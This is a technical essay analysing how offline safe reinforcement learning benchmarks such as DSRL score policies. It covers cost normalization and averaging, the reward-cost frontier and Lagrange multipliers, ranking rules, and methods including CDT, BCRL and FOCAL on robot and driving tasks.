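Liu and colleagues divide the safety cost by the limit before averaging, so the same unsafe step counts four times as much under a limit of 10 as under a limit of 40. A low score at a loose limit can still cancel out a violation at a strict one in the average. The table shows three invented policies or methods in Bullet-Safety-Gym.

| Cost return at κ = 10, 20, 40 | Normalized cost at each limit | Average | Result |
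|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 17, 17 | 1.70, 0.85, 0.425 | 0.99 | Counts as safe, but exceeds the strictest limit by 70 percent |
| 11, 21, 41 | 1.10, 1.05, 1.025 | 1.06 | Counts as unsafe, with one step too many at each limit |
| 30, 0, 0 | 3.00, 0, 0 | 1.00 | On the line, with triple the permitted cost at the strictest limit |

The first row is a policy that ignores κ altogether. The cutoff for such a policy follows from the formula. If its cost return is c at each of n limits κ₁ to κₙ, it counts as safe when

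$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c}{\kappa_i}\le 1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c\le\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1/\kappa_i}$$

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the limits. It is 3/0.175, or about 17.1, for limits of 10, 20 and 40, and twice that, about 34.3, for 20, 40 and 80. A policy whose behavior doesn't depend on the limit therefore passes in Bullet-Safety-Gym or MetaDrive with any cost return up to 17.1, but it breaks the strictest limit if its cost return is above 10. These undetected violations correspond to published average scores between 0.58 and 1.

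BC-All is just such a policy, and the effect shows up in its results. Its average cost is below 1 on seven of the 38 tasks. Multiplying those averages by the harmonic mean gives its approximate cost returns, and on four of the seven tasks the result is above the strictest limit of 20:

| Task | Average normalized cost | Approximate cost return | Normalized cost at κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.95 | 33 | 1.63 |
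| PointPush2 | 0.91 | 31 | 1.56 |
| CarPush2 | 0.90 | 31 | 1.54 |
| PointPush1 | 0.61 | 21 | 1.05 |

For methods that respond to κ, readers cannot recover the three separate scores from the average. An average of 0.9 may come from a method that stays just below every limit, or from one that exceeds the strictest limit but stays far below the other two. Failure is most likely at the strictest limit because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a low limit leaves few safe episodes to learn from and many tempting ones.

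Averaging also affects the reward and can produce a pair of scores that no policy achieved. Suppose a method has normalized rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at the three cost limits, with normalized costs of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6. The table would list a reward of 0.50 and a cost of 0.97, which counts as safe. But the two policies that stayed within their limits had rewards of only 0.2 and 0.4, and the policy that exceeded its limit contributed most of the average reward.

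Liu and colleagues compare their average to the area under a curve, a common way to summarize a classifier's performance over many decision thresholds. The comparison is imperfect because a cost limit stands for a requirement. Someone who wants a classifier that works well in general may accept a weak result at one threshold in exchange for a strong one at another, but an operator who needs at most 10 unsafe steps doesn't benefit from a method that behaves well when 40 are allowed. A table with one column per limit would solve the problem but would be three times as wide.

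### Averaging over the tasks

DSRL's table also gives an average for each simulator, where low costs on some tasks again offset high costs on others. BC-Safe's cost averages 0.75 across the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but it exceeds 1 on four of them, with 1.07 on SwimmerVelocity, 1.10 on PointButton2, 1.38 on CarCircle1 and 3.38 on CarCircle2. Each task's cost is itself an average over the limits, so the method may also have broken individual limits on other tasks.

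Averages can mislead in the other direction too, because normalized cost cannot fall below 0 but can rise very high. A task without any violations can offset only one point of excess cost in another task. Long tasks can distort an average far more than short ones. If every unsafe step costs 1, a policy that is unsafe at every step has a normalized cost of about 5.8 in BallRun, which lasts 100 steps, about 29 in a Safety-Gymnasium task of 1,000 steps, and 58 in MetaDrive.

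BCQ-Lag's result on HalfCheetahVelocity is the most extreme in the table, at 18.21. It alone lifts the method's average over the 21 tasks from 2.55 to 3.29. The median, which a single outlier barely affects, is 2.13. (The score is high even by the standards of the dangerous data. No recorded episode of that task has a cost return above 250, and a policy with a cost return of 250 at every limit would average only 7.3. The trained robot must have broken the speed limit for longer than any robot in the recordings.)

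The choice of tasks can change the verdict on a method. The main table of the preprint covers only what Liu and colleagues call representative datasets, including three of the nine MetaDrive tasks. The journal table has all nine. The results on the three shared tasks are identical in both versions, yet the averages point in opposite directions:

| Method | Average cost, three MetaDrive tasks | Average cost, all nine |
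|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1.01 | 2.05 |

BC-Safe looks unsafe and slightly worse than BCQ-Lag on the sample of three tasks, but safe and far better on the full set of nine. Most of the difference for BC-Safe comes from the hardsparse task, where its cost is 3.25, compared with at most 0.40 on each of the other eight tasks. That result makes up a third of the small sample but only a ninth of the full set.

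The number of tasks on which a method stays within the limit is less affected by one extreme result than the average cost is. BC-Safe stays within the limit on 17 of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and BCQ-Lag on six. However, a cost of 1.07 and a cost of 18.21 count equally as failures. Having both figures helps in cases like CDT. Its average cost in Bullet-Safety-Gym is 1.04, which counts as unsafe, but it is within the limit on five of the eight tasks, and without AntCircle (1.78) the average would drop to 0.93.

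### Comparing scores between papers

Readers can't judge an agent's behavior from its normalized cost unless they know the cost limit κ. For example, a cost return of 15 in a Bullet-Safety-Gym task gives a normalized cost of 0.75 at κ = 20, which passes comfortably, but 3 at κ = 5, which clearly fails.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* describes its procedure as the standard DSRL protocol. It uses DSRL's datasets and formulas, with three seeds and 20 episodes per seed. But it tests at only one cost limit per simulator, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, which is half of DSRL's strictest limit. Each entry therefore summarizes 60 episodes instead of 180.

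For a policy that ignores κ, the harmonic mean gives the conversion between the two papers' cost scores. The ratio is 34.3/10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 17.1/5 for the other two simulators, which is about 3.43 in both cases, so the same policy would have a cost score about 3.4 times as high in the newer paper. Both papers include behavior cloning on the full dataset, which can be used to test this.

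| Task | Normalized cost in DSRL | Implied cost return | Normalized cost at κ = 10 | Implied cost return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 1.05 | 36 | 3.30 | 33 |
| CarButton2 | 1.24 | 43 | 4.47 | 45 |
| AntVelocity | 3.72 | 128 | 12.19 | 122 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 4.72 | 162 | 2.98 | 30 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 13.10 | 449 | 17.93 | 179 |

On the first three tasks, the scores differ by a factor of three or more, although the cloned policies behaved almost alike. On CarGoal2, behavior cloning just misses the cost limit under one score and appears to far exceed it under the other, purely because the divisors differ. In the last two rows, the cost returns themselves differ by a factor of 2.5 or more, so the two groups' cloned policies must have behaved differently, perhaps because of training settings or random seeds. Correcting for κ removes the disagreement caused by the divisor, but not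 these differences in behavior.

The conversion fails for methods that take κ into account, because such a method should choose safer actions when the limit drops. CDT's cost on DroneRun is 0.79 in DSRL. Multiplying that by 3.43 gives 2.7, but the newer paper reports 0.30. On CarButton2 the conversion gives 5.4, well below the reported 12.87. Measuring how a method that uses κ performs at the new limit requires a new test.

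The simulator averages also differ because the newer paper uses only nine of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and five of those nine are Velocity tasks, on which CDT does well. In DSRL's own results, at its own limits, CDT's average cost is 1.06 over all 21 tasks and would be 0.85 over the newer paper's nine. Even after a perfect correction for the limits, the two averages would still cover different sets of tasks.

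The ± figures also call for some caution, because several of those for the older methods are identical to two decimals in both papers even though the scores beside them differ. CPQ's cost on CarButton1 is 9.66 ± 5.71 in DSRL and 40.06 ± 5.71 in the newer table. BCQ-Lag's cost on HalfCheetahVelocity changes from 18.21 ± 8.29 to 57.06 ± 8.29, and CDT's on CarButton2 from 1.58 ± 0.02 to 12.87 ± 0.02. The newer table probably reuses the old spreads, since new runs at a different limit would be unlikely to reproduce them so exactly. If so, they give no information about the new scores.

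### Discounted training, undiscounted testing

A cost critic usually estimates a discounted cost return, while the test uses the plain sum, so a researcher has to convert the limit before training. If violations are spread evenly over an episode of T steps, a limit of κ on the plain sum corresponds to a limit on the discounted sum of

$$\kappa_\gamma=\kappa\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a limit of 20 becomes 2.0. A researcher who compared the critic's estimate directly with 20 would be permitting about 200 unsafe steps, and the policy would score about 10 in the test even if the critic were perfect. The mismatch is much smaller in BallRun, which has 100 steps, so a limit of 10 becomes 6.3.

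The conversion is accurate only to the extent that violations are evenly spaced. With the same discount factor, a violation 300 steps into the episode has a weight of 0.05. A policy that drives safely at first and recklessly toward the end can therefore have a low discounted cost from the starting state and still fail the test, where every step has a weight of 1.

The gap between the training aim and the score is wider for FOCAL. Its paper uses discounted sums to define the general problem, but the method doesn't use the limit κ during training. It labels each recorded state −1 if the cost there is zero and 25 if there is any cost, and like FISOR it aims for zero violations. The researchers use κ only afterward, when they divide the final cost return by it. On the MetaDrive task mediummean, FOCAL's average cost return is 4.7 per drive. With a limit of 5, its normalized cost is 0.94, so it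 counts as safe, although any violation is a failure by the standard it was trained on.

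## What the trade-off between reward and cost means

Whether a policy's reward and cost scores are good depends on the best reward attainable within the cost limit, and on how much reward a person would give up to avoid some harm. CMDP theory describes which combinations of reward and cost are possible. Choosing among them requires a judgment about harm, and the common ways of ranking policies rest on different judgments.

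### The best reward at each limit

For a given task, let J*(κ) be the highest expected reward return that any policy can reach while keeping its expected cost return within κ:

$$J^*(\kappa)=\max_{\pi}\ \{\,\mathbb{E}[R]\ :\ \mathbb{E}[C]\le\kappa\,\}$$

The graph of this function is the task's *reward-cost frontier*. It never falls as κ grows, because every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. It goes flat once κ is large enough to allow the policy with the most reward. The frontier can also have a left end, below which no policy meets the limit. For example, if unavoidable collisions with other drivers give even the most careful policy an expected cost of 5, no policy meets a limit of 3.

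The reward frontier that Liu and colleagues draw follows the upper edge of their recorded data, which consists of single episodes, some of them lucky. J* instead depends on a policy's average result over many episodes, and it includes policies that nobody has recorded or trained. It cannot be calculated exactly for tasks as large as DSRL's, but it can be for a small enough world. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) used linear programming to compute the best policy at two cost limits on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal and each move goes as intended only with some probability. When the moves became too unreliable, the program had no solution because no policy could stay within the limit.

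### Mixing a careful policy with a reckless one

Suppose that policy A earns 60 at a cost of 0, policy B earns 100 at a cost of 50, and κ is 20. B breaks the limit, while A leaves the whole allowance unused. An operator can do better than A by drawing lots before each episode and using B 40 percent of the time:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=0.6\cdot 60+0.4\cdot 100=76,\qquad \mathbb{E}[C]=0.6\cdot 0+0.4\cdot 50=20$$

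The mixture satisfies the constraint exactly and earns 16 more than A, although 40 percent of its episodes have a cost of 50.

The same construction proves that the frontier is concave, meaning that it never lies below a straight line between two of its points. Take the best policy for a limit κ₁ and the best policy for a limit κ₂, and use the one for κ₁ in a share θ of the episodes. The mixture has an expected cost of at most θκ₁ + (1 − θ)κ₂ and an expected reward of θJ*(κ₁) + (1 − θ)J*(κ₂). The best policy at that intermediate limit must do at least as well, so

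$$J^*(\theta\kappa_1+(1-\theta)\kappa_2)\ \ge\ \theta J^*(\kappa_1)+(1-\theta)J^*(\kappa_2)$$

The gain in reward from each further unit of permitted cost stays the same or shrinks as the cost limit rises. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) credits this result to a 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues.

The underlying theory is largely Altman's. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. A policy can achieve a set of frequencies exactly when they are nonnegative and satisfy certain linear equations. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward within a cost limit is therefore a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. *Constrained Markov decision processes with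 total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) also gives a linear program that computes optimal mixtures of deterministic policies. A and B form a mixture of deterministic policies if each always takes the same action in the same state.

The operator doesn't have to draw lots once per episode. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post that explains Altman's results, shows that a policy which randomizes its action in each state can reproduce the occupancy measure of any other policy, and with it the same expected reward and cost. (His proof is for discounted sums. With episodes of fixed length, the state has to include the time left.)

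In another of his examples, the best policy depends on where the episodes start. An agent begins in a left or a right state and acts once. Moving from left to right earns 1 point of reward but subtracts 1 from a second total, which has to average at least 0. Staying on the right adds 1 to both, and staying on the left changes neither. If three episodes in four start on the left, the best policy moves right in a third of those and earns 0.5 on average. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint never moves, and it earns 0.25. If only half the episodes start on the left, the best policy always moves. The easy starts on the right add to the second total and offset what moving from the left subtracts, so a frontier holds only for a particular mix of starting conditions. If a benchmark's maintainers changed the share of easy layouts, the best reward at κ = 20 would change too,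 even with identical robots and hazards.

Randomizing can be hard to defend outside a simulator. Szepesvári mentions that in autonomous driving it raises questions of accountability and explanation, since an injured person could learn that the car had chosen its action at random. If an operator has only A and B and refuses to randomize, the best reward is 60 for every limit below 50 and jumps to 100 at 50, so the concave frontier becomes a step function. Refusing to randomize also makes the computation much harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem of this kind.

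### The slope as an exchange rate

Between A and B, the frontier rises by 40 points of reward over 50 units of cost, a slope of 0.8. Raising the limit from 20 to 21 therefore lets the agent earn 0.8 more. This slope is the Lagrange multiplier λ*, the value of the adjustable fine at which the constrained problem is in balance. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on searching knowledge graphs under budgets for time and text, states the relation as

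$$\frac{\partial J^*(\kappa)}{\partial\kappa}=\lambda^*$$

under standard regularity conditions. Economists call such a quantity a shadow price, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) likewise describes the multiplier as a price. Its unit is reward per unit of cost.

The price is only reliable near the current limit. Because the frontier is concave, the multiplier bounds the gain from loosening the limit by any amount Δ:

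$$J^*(\kappa+\Delta)\ \le\ J^*(\kappa)+\lambda^*\Delta$$

Extrapolating from κ = 20 with λ* = 0.8 gives a reward of up to 124 points at a limit of 80. If B is the policy with the highest reward, the true figure is 100, because the frontier is flat beyond κ = 50 and the multiplier there is zero. At κ = 50 itself, any multiplier between 0 and 0.8 is valid.

A researcher who knew λ* still could not drop the constraint and maximize reward minus λ* times cost, because no fixed fine singles out the right mixture of A and B. Szepesvári calls the argument for doing so seriously flawed. With a fine of 0.8, A scores 60 and B scores 100 − 0.8 × 50, which is also 60. Every mixture of the two scores 60 as well, so the sum gives no reason to pick the one that uses B 40 percent of the time. With a fine of 0.79, B scores higher and the agent breaks the limit in expectation. With a fine of 0.81, A scores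 higher and the agent gives up 16 points that it could have earned within the limit.

This can cause trouble in training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a common arrangement in which the policy adapts quickly to the current fine while the fine changes slowly. In a simulated problem with one state and two actions, Szepesvári found that this arrangement kept the policy swinging between the two extremes while the fine settled. He proposes changing the policy slowly and the fine quickly instead, though he says he has seen no complete analysis of this approach. The Lagrangian methods in DSRL adjust the fine with a feedback controller, which may dampen the swings. If it doesn't, the policy that researchers save could resemble A or B depending on when they stop training.

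### Three ways to rank a pair of scores

Liu and colleagues propose four criteria for judging offline safe learning, in order of importance: keeping within the safety limit, collecting reward, coping with unfamiliar or poor data, and resisting outliers. Their main benchmark covers the first two. In their result tables, bold marks every method with a normalized cost below 1, gray marks the unsafe methods, and blue marks the safe method with the highest reward.

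In a Pareto comparison, which uses no cost limit, one policy dominates another if it is no worse in either reward or cost and better in at least one. Every policy that no other policy dominates remains a candidate. A weighted sum instead ranks the policies by reward minus a weight w times cost.

Applied to the published scores on the Bullet-Safety-Gym task CarCircle, which are averages over three cost limits, the rules disagree:

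| Method | Reward | Cost | Safety first | Pareto | Reward − 0.1 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.75 | 0.95 | Best | Undominated | 0.655 |
| CPQ | 0.71 | 0.33 | Second | Undominated | 0.677 |
| BC-Safe | 0.50 | 0.84 | Third | Dominated | 0.416 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.74 | 2.18 | Unsafe | Dominated | 0.522 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.63 | 1.89 | Unsafe | Dominated | 0.441 |
| BC-All | 0.58 | 3.74 | Unsafe | Dominated | 0.206 |
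| COptiDICE | 0.49 | 3.14 | Unsafe | Dominated | 0.176 |

CDT gets the blue mark over CPQ because its reward is 0.04 higher, although its cost is nearly three times as high. Under the safety-first rule, harm below the limit doesn't affect a policy's rank, and no amount of reward makes up for harm that takes a policy over the limit. The argument for this rule is that it matches the constrained problem the methods are meant to solve. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that "reward signals rank feasible policies", while cost determines whether a policy is feasible. They add that an error in predicting reward makes an agent perform worse, while an error in predicting cost can make it break the constraint. The rule also suits an operator whose limit is set by someone else, such as a regulator who won't accept faster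 delivery as compensation for a collision.

The Pareto comparison assumes only that more reward and less harm are better, so people who disagree about how much weight to give an accident can still agree that CPQ beats BC-Safe on this task. But the resulting ranking is incomplete. No policy beats CDT or CPQ, and none beats A, B or any of their mixtures in the earlier example, so an operator who has to install one policy needs another criterion to choose among them.

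The weighted sum counts every unit of harm equally, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. This is reasonable where harm is mostly financial, such as scraped paint. The weighted sum also yields a complete ranking and makes explicit how much reward offsets a unit of harm, so others can dispute it. Szepesvári connects the idea to reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton's hypothesis that everything people mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. But small changes in the weight can reverse the ranking of two agents. On CarCircle, CPQ beats CDT only if w is above about 0.065. BEAR-Lag, with more than double the permitted cost, beats BC-Safe unless w exceeds 0.18. And because normalized cost is divided by κ, the same weight penalizes an unsafe step by a different amount at each limit.

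Safety first seems the best default of the three for comparing methods on a benchmark, since every method in the table addresses the same stated problem. It still gives odd results in some cases.

### Near misses and idle policies

Liu and colleagues print BCQ-Lag's normalized cost of 0.99 on PointPush2 in bold and BEAR-Lag's 1.01 on CarGoal2 in gray. Under a limit of 20, these costs differ by less than half an unsafe step in an episode of 1,000 steps. They print CPQ's cost of 12.51 on CarButton2 in the same gray, though it is about twelve and a half times the limit.

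Any limit, such as a speed limit, creates a sharp cutoff like this, but readers can also see the numbers next to the shading.

Costs of 0.99 and 0.10 get the same bold type because both are below the limit. Su and colleagues show why the difference can matter, using a simplified driving task in which the car gets more reward for going faster but is penalized above a speed of 10. A policy trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often exceeded that speed. A policy also trained on slower driving kept a margin and stayed below it. Two policies with acceptable average costs may therefore respond quite differently to a slightly worse road. The lower cost is some evidence of greater robustness, even though it doesn't affect the bolding.

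A policy that achieves nothing can also meet the cost limit, as CPQ does on the nine MetaDrive tasks with an average reward of −0.06 and a cost of 0.06. Newer methods have the same problem. Brahmanage and Kumar tested CCAC, a 2025 method that accepts different cost limits, on the same tasks and found an average reward of −0.06 and a cost of 0.07. They mark CCAC as safe on all nine tasks, but mark LSPC, another recent method, as unsafe with a reward of 0.74 and a cost of 1.24. The safety-first rule therefore ranks a car that makes no useful progress above one that completes much of the task but exceeds the limit by about a quarter. That may be the right verdict if the cost represents injuries, because an operator can always choose not to use the car, but it is a poor guide to which method learned more about driving.

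The rule ranks idle policies last among safe methods because it orders those methods by reward. Liu and colleagues also say they want to avoid overly conservative agents. A Pareto comparison penalizes idleness less. CPQ has the lowest average cost of the seven methods on MetaDrive, so none of the others can dominate it. The weighted sum ranks CPQ last at w = 0.1 and would rank it above CDT only if w were above about 0.65.

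Brahmanage and Kumar's maritime test shows how closely low harm and failure can go together. They trained four methods on records of ship traffic in the Singapore Strait and measured, among other things, how often the ships came into close quarters with others and how often they completed the task:

| Policy | Close-quarters rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| LSPC | 0.17 | 0.23 |
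| CAPS | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| BCRL (their own method) | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Expert | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The ranking by safety is the reverse of the ranking by success. CCAC's ships averaged 21 meters per second, almost five times the expert's speed, and strayed far from the expert's route. They may have had few close encounters partly because they left the areas where the other ships were. A minimum reward, such as half of what a competent human achieves, would exclude a policy like this before anyone compared costs. The benchmark doesn't set a minimum, so someone would also have to choose one.

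### What the limit stands for

An agent gets no reward for unused allowance, so wherever the frontier slopes upward, the best policy uses its entire allowance, as the mixture of A and B does. A limit of 20 unsafe steps then works as a target. CDT, which receives the limit as a target cost, behaves roughly this way, with a normalized cost between 0.91 and 1.07 on four of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. An operator who wants far fewer unsafe steps than the limit allows should therefore lower the limit.

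Choosing the cost limit κ implicitly sets an exchange rate between reward and cost. With A and B available, an operator who stops at κ = 20 turns down 0.8 points of reward for each further unit of cost. If the reward is 1 point per meter, that operator has decided that 80 centimeters of progress isn't worth one more step in the forbidden zone. Someone who thinks it is worth it should raise the limit. The slope helps people choose κ because they can judge this concrete trade more easily than an abstract limit.

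The limits in DSRL didn't come from this kind of reasoning. Liu and colleagues list them in a table of hyperparameters, together with batch sizes and learning rates. The same limits apply to a ball leaving a corridor and a car colliding with traffic, and the paper doesn't estimate how much harm a person would accept for any of them. "Safe at κ = 10" means that a method stayed within the limit it was given, and any application would need a separate justification for choosing 10.

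### Tasks with little to trade

Some tasks barely test the trade-off. On HalfCheetahVelocity, CDT has a reward of 1.00 and a cost of 0.01, so it matches the best recorded episode to two decimals with almost no violations. BCQ-Lag gets 0.05 more reward but incurs eighteen times the permitted cost. CDT has a better weighted sum than all six other methods for any w between about 0.003 and 35, so people with very different views of harm would still choose the same policy.

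Walker2dVelocity is similar. BC-All and BC-Safe both have a reward of 0.79, but their costs are 3.88 and 0.04. On AntVelocity, both have a reward of 0.98, with costs of 3.72 and 0.29. The frontier in these tasks must be close to flat over the relevant range, so the extra violations add almost no reward. The recorded Velocity data still slope upward, but that slope can come from the difference between very slow and moderately fast runners. A good score on such a task shows that a method can avoid unnecessary violations, but gives little information about what it would do if speed and safety conflicted strongly, as they do in Circle.

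### Reward as a curve over the limit

Researchers could report a method's expected reward and expected cost at each of many limits, instead of one averaged pair. One line would show the reward at each κ, and another would show the actual cost, ideally at or below κ. Readers could then look up the limit they care about and see where loosening it further stops increasing the reward.

Methods that take the limit as an input, such as CDT, CAPS, CCAC, LSPC and BCRL, can produce such a curve without further training. BCRL, for example, attaches a randomly drawn budget to each recorded step during training, so the finished policy can start an episode with any budget. A curve of 20 limits, with three seeds per limit and 20 episodes per seed, requires 1,200 simulated episodes.

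A curve can also show that a policy earns less reward than is possible at the same expected cost. Suppose a method earns rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 at cost limits κ of 10, 20 and 40, and its cost equals the limit each time. Using the policy for κ = 10 in a random two-thirds of the episodes and the one for κ = 40 in the rest also has an expected cost of 20, but it earns an expected reward of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the policy trained for κ = 20.

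The best comparison would put the method's curve next to the true frontier. Brahmanage and Kumar could make this comparison at two limits in their grid world. BCRL stayed within the limit and earned slightly less than the optimum when the moves were noisy, but the gap closed as the noise fell. On the DSRL tasks the optimum is unknown, so researchers can only compare different methods' curves with each other. Those curves may cross, and if one method is better below κ = 15 and another above it, an operator has to choose a limit before asking which method is better.

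## What published scores show

In DSRL's 2023 comparison, the methods that earned the most reward often exceeded the cost limits, and the method that most often stayed within them earned little reward. Two methods from 2026, BCRL and FOCAL, have average costs below the limit on every task their developers tested. On the driving tasks, BCRL earns far more reward than earlier methods that stayed within the limits. The gains are much smaller on the robot tasks, and no safe method earns much reward on the Button tasks.

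### The 2023 comparison

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods on all 38 tasks. Each cell gives the average normalized reward, then the average normalized cost. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (κ = 20, 40, 80) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (κ = 10, 20, 40) | MetaDrive (κ = 10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
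| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

BC-All and BC-Safe use the same imitation method and differ only in their data. Removing the unsafe episodes lowered the reward by 0.12 in the first two simulators and by 0.24 in MetaDrive, and it cut the cost by about three quarters. BC-Safe stayed within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that it does so "across all tasks", but their table shows it over the limit on seven, including CarCircle2, where its cost was 3.38. Filtering guarantees only that the recorded episodes are safe. A policy trained on them can still drift into situations that no safe episode contains, where it has no example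 to imitate.

CDT earned more than BC-Safe on average in every simulator, but it stayed within the limit on only 21 tasks. Its violations were mild compared with others in the table, with a worst cost of 2.53. Liu and colleagues say that it struggles with complex, highly random tasks. This may be because CDT learns which actions preceded a given combination of reward and cost in the records, and in tasks with random layouts some of the best combinations were due to luck.

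The Q-learning methods often either exceeded the cost limit or earned almost no reward. BCQ-Lag stayed within the limit on eight tasks. CPQ stayed within it on 20, but its reward was 0.04 or lower on 14 of those. On the four Button tasks, CPQ earned rewards of 0.37 to 0.69 at between 3 and 13 times the permitted cost. COptiDICE, which doesn't use Q-learning, was just as erratic. It scored 0.87 on CarRun with no violations but had a cost of 8.61 on PointCircle2.

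### How a cost critic's error changes the verdict

Liu and colleagues attribute the swings in the Q-learning methods' results to errors in estimating cost. A Lagrangian method such as BCQ-Lag adjusts its penalty weight λ according to the critic's cost estimate. If more reward is available at higher cost, training should settle where that estimate equals the cost limit κ.

Now suppose that the critic is wrong by a constant e, so that it reports C + e for a policy whose true cost return is C. Training settles where C + e = κ, and the normalized cost in the result table comes out as

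$$\frac{C}{\kappa}=1-\frac{e}{\kappa}$$

With κ = 10, a method scores 1.1 and counts as unsafe if the critic underestimates its cost by one unsafe step (e = −1), but scores 0.9 and counts as safe if the critic overestimates by one step. At κ = 40, the same two errors give 1.025 and 0.975. The critic's error changes the score more under the stricter limit, but under both limits its direction determines whether the method counts as safe.

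An error of one step is small compared with the range of costs the critic has to cover. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 10 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted limit of about 1. A policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of about 100, so the whole limit is about 1 percent of the critic's range.

The same flaw in a reward critic would be harmless, because adding a constant to the estimated reward of every action doesn't change which action ranks first. The cost estimate, however, has to be right in absolute terms because the method compares it with a fixed number.

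Larger errors produce the two extremes in the table:

- If the critic reports a cost of 8 for a policy that really incurs 180, the limit of 10 appears to hold. The fine falls to zero, and the method goes on to maximize reward as if there were no constraint.
- If the critic adds 12 to every estimate, even a parked car appears to break the limit. The fine keeps rising, the cost term swamps the reward, and the agent learns to do as little as possible.

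Without a safeguard, the critic is more likely to underestimate cost than to overestimate it, because training favors actions whose cost the critic has guessed too low. CPQ's safeguard treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and ignores the future reward that follows them, which can cause the opposite error. If the critic flags nearly all actions as unsafe, they all look equally worthless, and the agent has no reason to move.

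This explanation fits the scores well, but Liu and colleagues don't report the critics' estimates alongside the true costs, so their results can't confirm it. An experiment with BCRL comes closer to doing so.

### Methods since 2024

FISOR (2024) aims for no violations, so it avoids the comparison with κ. Its critic estimates the worst future violation, and it generates actions with a diffusion model, which refines random noise in several passes.

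Three methods from 2025 can handle different limits on safety cost without retraining. CAPS (Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching) switches between trained policies to suit the limit. CCAC (Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic) gives its policy the limit as an input. LSPC first learns a generative model of the recorded actions, then searches within that model for actions that earn high reward.

B2R, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a sequence model like CDT. CDT treats the target cost as a value to hit, just as it does the target reward, whereas B2R treats the target cost as an upper limit. B2R relabels every recorded episode that stays within the limit so that its target cost equals the limit, even if its actual cost was lower. The model can then learn from all of these episodes, including the careful driving that kept a margin below the limit in the speed penalty example.

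BCRL (Budget-Conditioned Reachability RL), by Brahmanage and Kumar, handles safety separately from reward. It first trains a cost critic, ignoring reward, to estimate Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent carries a budget δ, which starts from the cost limit, and an action is admissible only if Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ. An ordinary offline learner then maximizes reward using the recorded steps that are admissible under their budgets. BCRL has no penalty to tune, and its cost critic stays fixed as the policy improves.

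The obvious way to update the budget is to subtract each cost as it arises. That works in a predictable world but fails in a random one. Suppose that the budget is 8 and an action has an expected future cost of 6, because it leads with equal probability to a state where the minimum is 2 or a state where it is 10. (Assume no immediate cost and no discounting.) After bad luck the agent has a budget of 8 in a state that needs at least 10, so no action is admissible. Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the next budget to

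$$\delta'=V_C(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where V_C(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state. The agent always receives enough for the state it is in, plus whatever slack it had before. In the example, the slack is 2, so the next budget is 4 or 12, which averages to 8. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy choosing only admissible actions keeps its expected discounted cost within the limit, provided that some policy can. The proof assumes an exact critic. They also concede that the rule may exclude some policies that satisfy the limit, so BCRL can be stricter than the problem requires.

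FOCAL (Feasibility-Optimized Conditional Actor Learning), from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, builds on FISOR. It keeps FISOR's division of states into feasible ones, from which a policy can avoid every violation, and infeasible ones. Its actor is a network that turns a state and a random vector into an action resembling the recorded ones. Training adjusts the action toward higher estimated reward in states judged feasible, and toward a smaller estimated violation in those judged infeasible. Each recorded step is used for only one of these goals, so nobody has to choose a weight between reward and safety.

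FISOR and several related methods instead imitate each recorded action with a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated advantage divided by a temperature. If the critic overestimates an action's advantage by three times the temperature, the action's weight rises about twentyfold, so a few errors can dominate what the policy learns. FOCAL updates its policy along the critic's gradient, and the FOCAL paper proves that the variance of these updates grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's error. The corresponding result for exponential weights assumes the weights are uncapped, although working implementations cap them.

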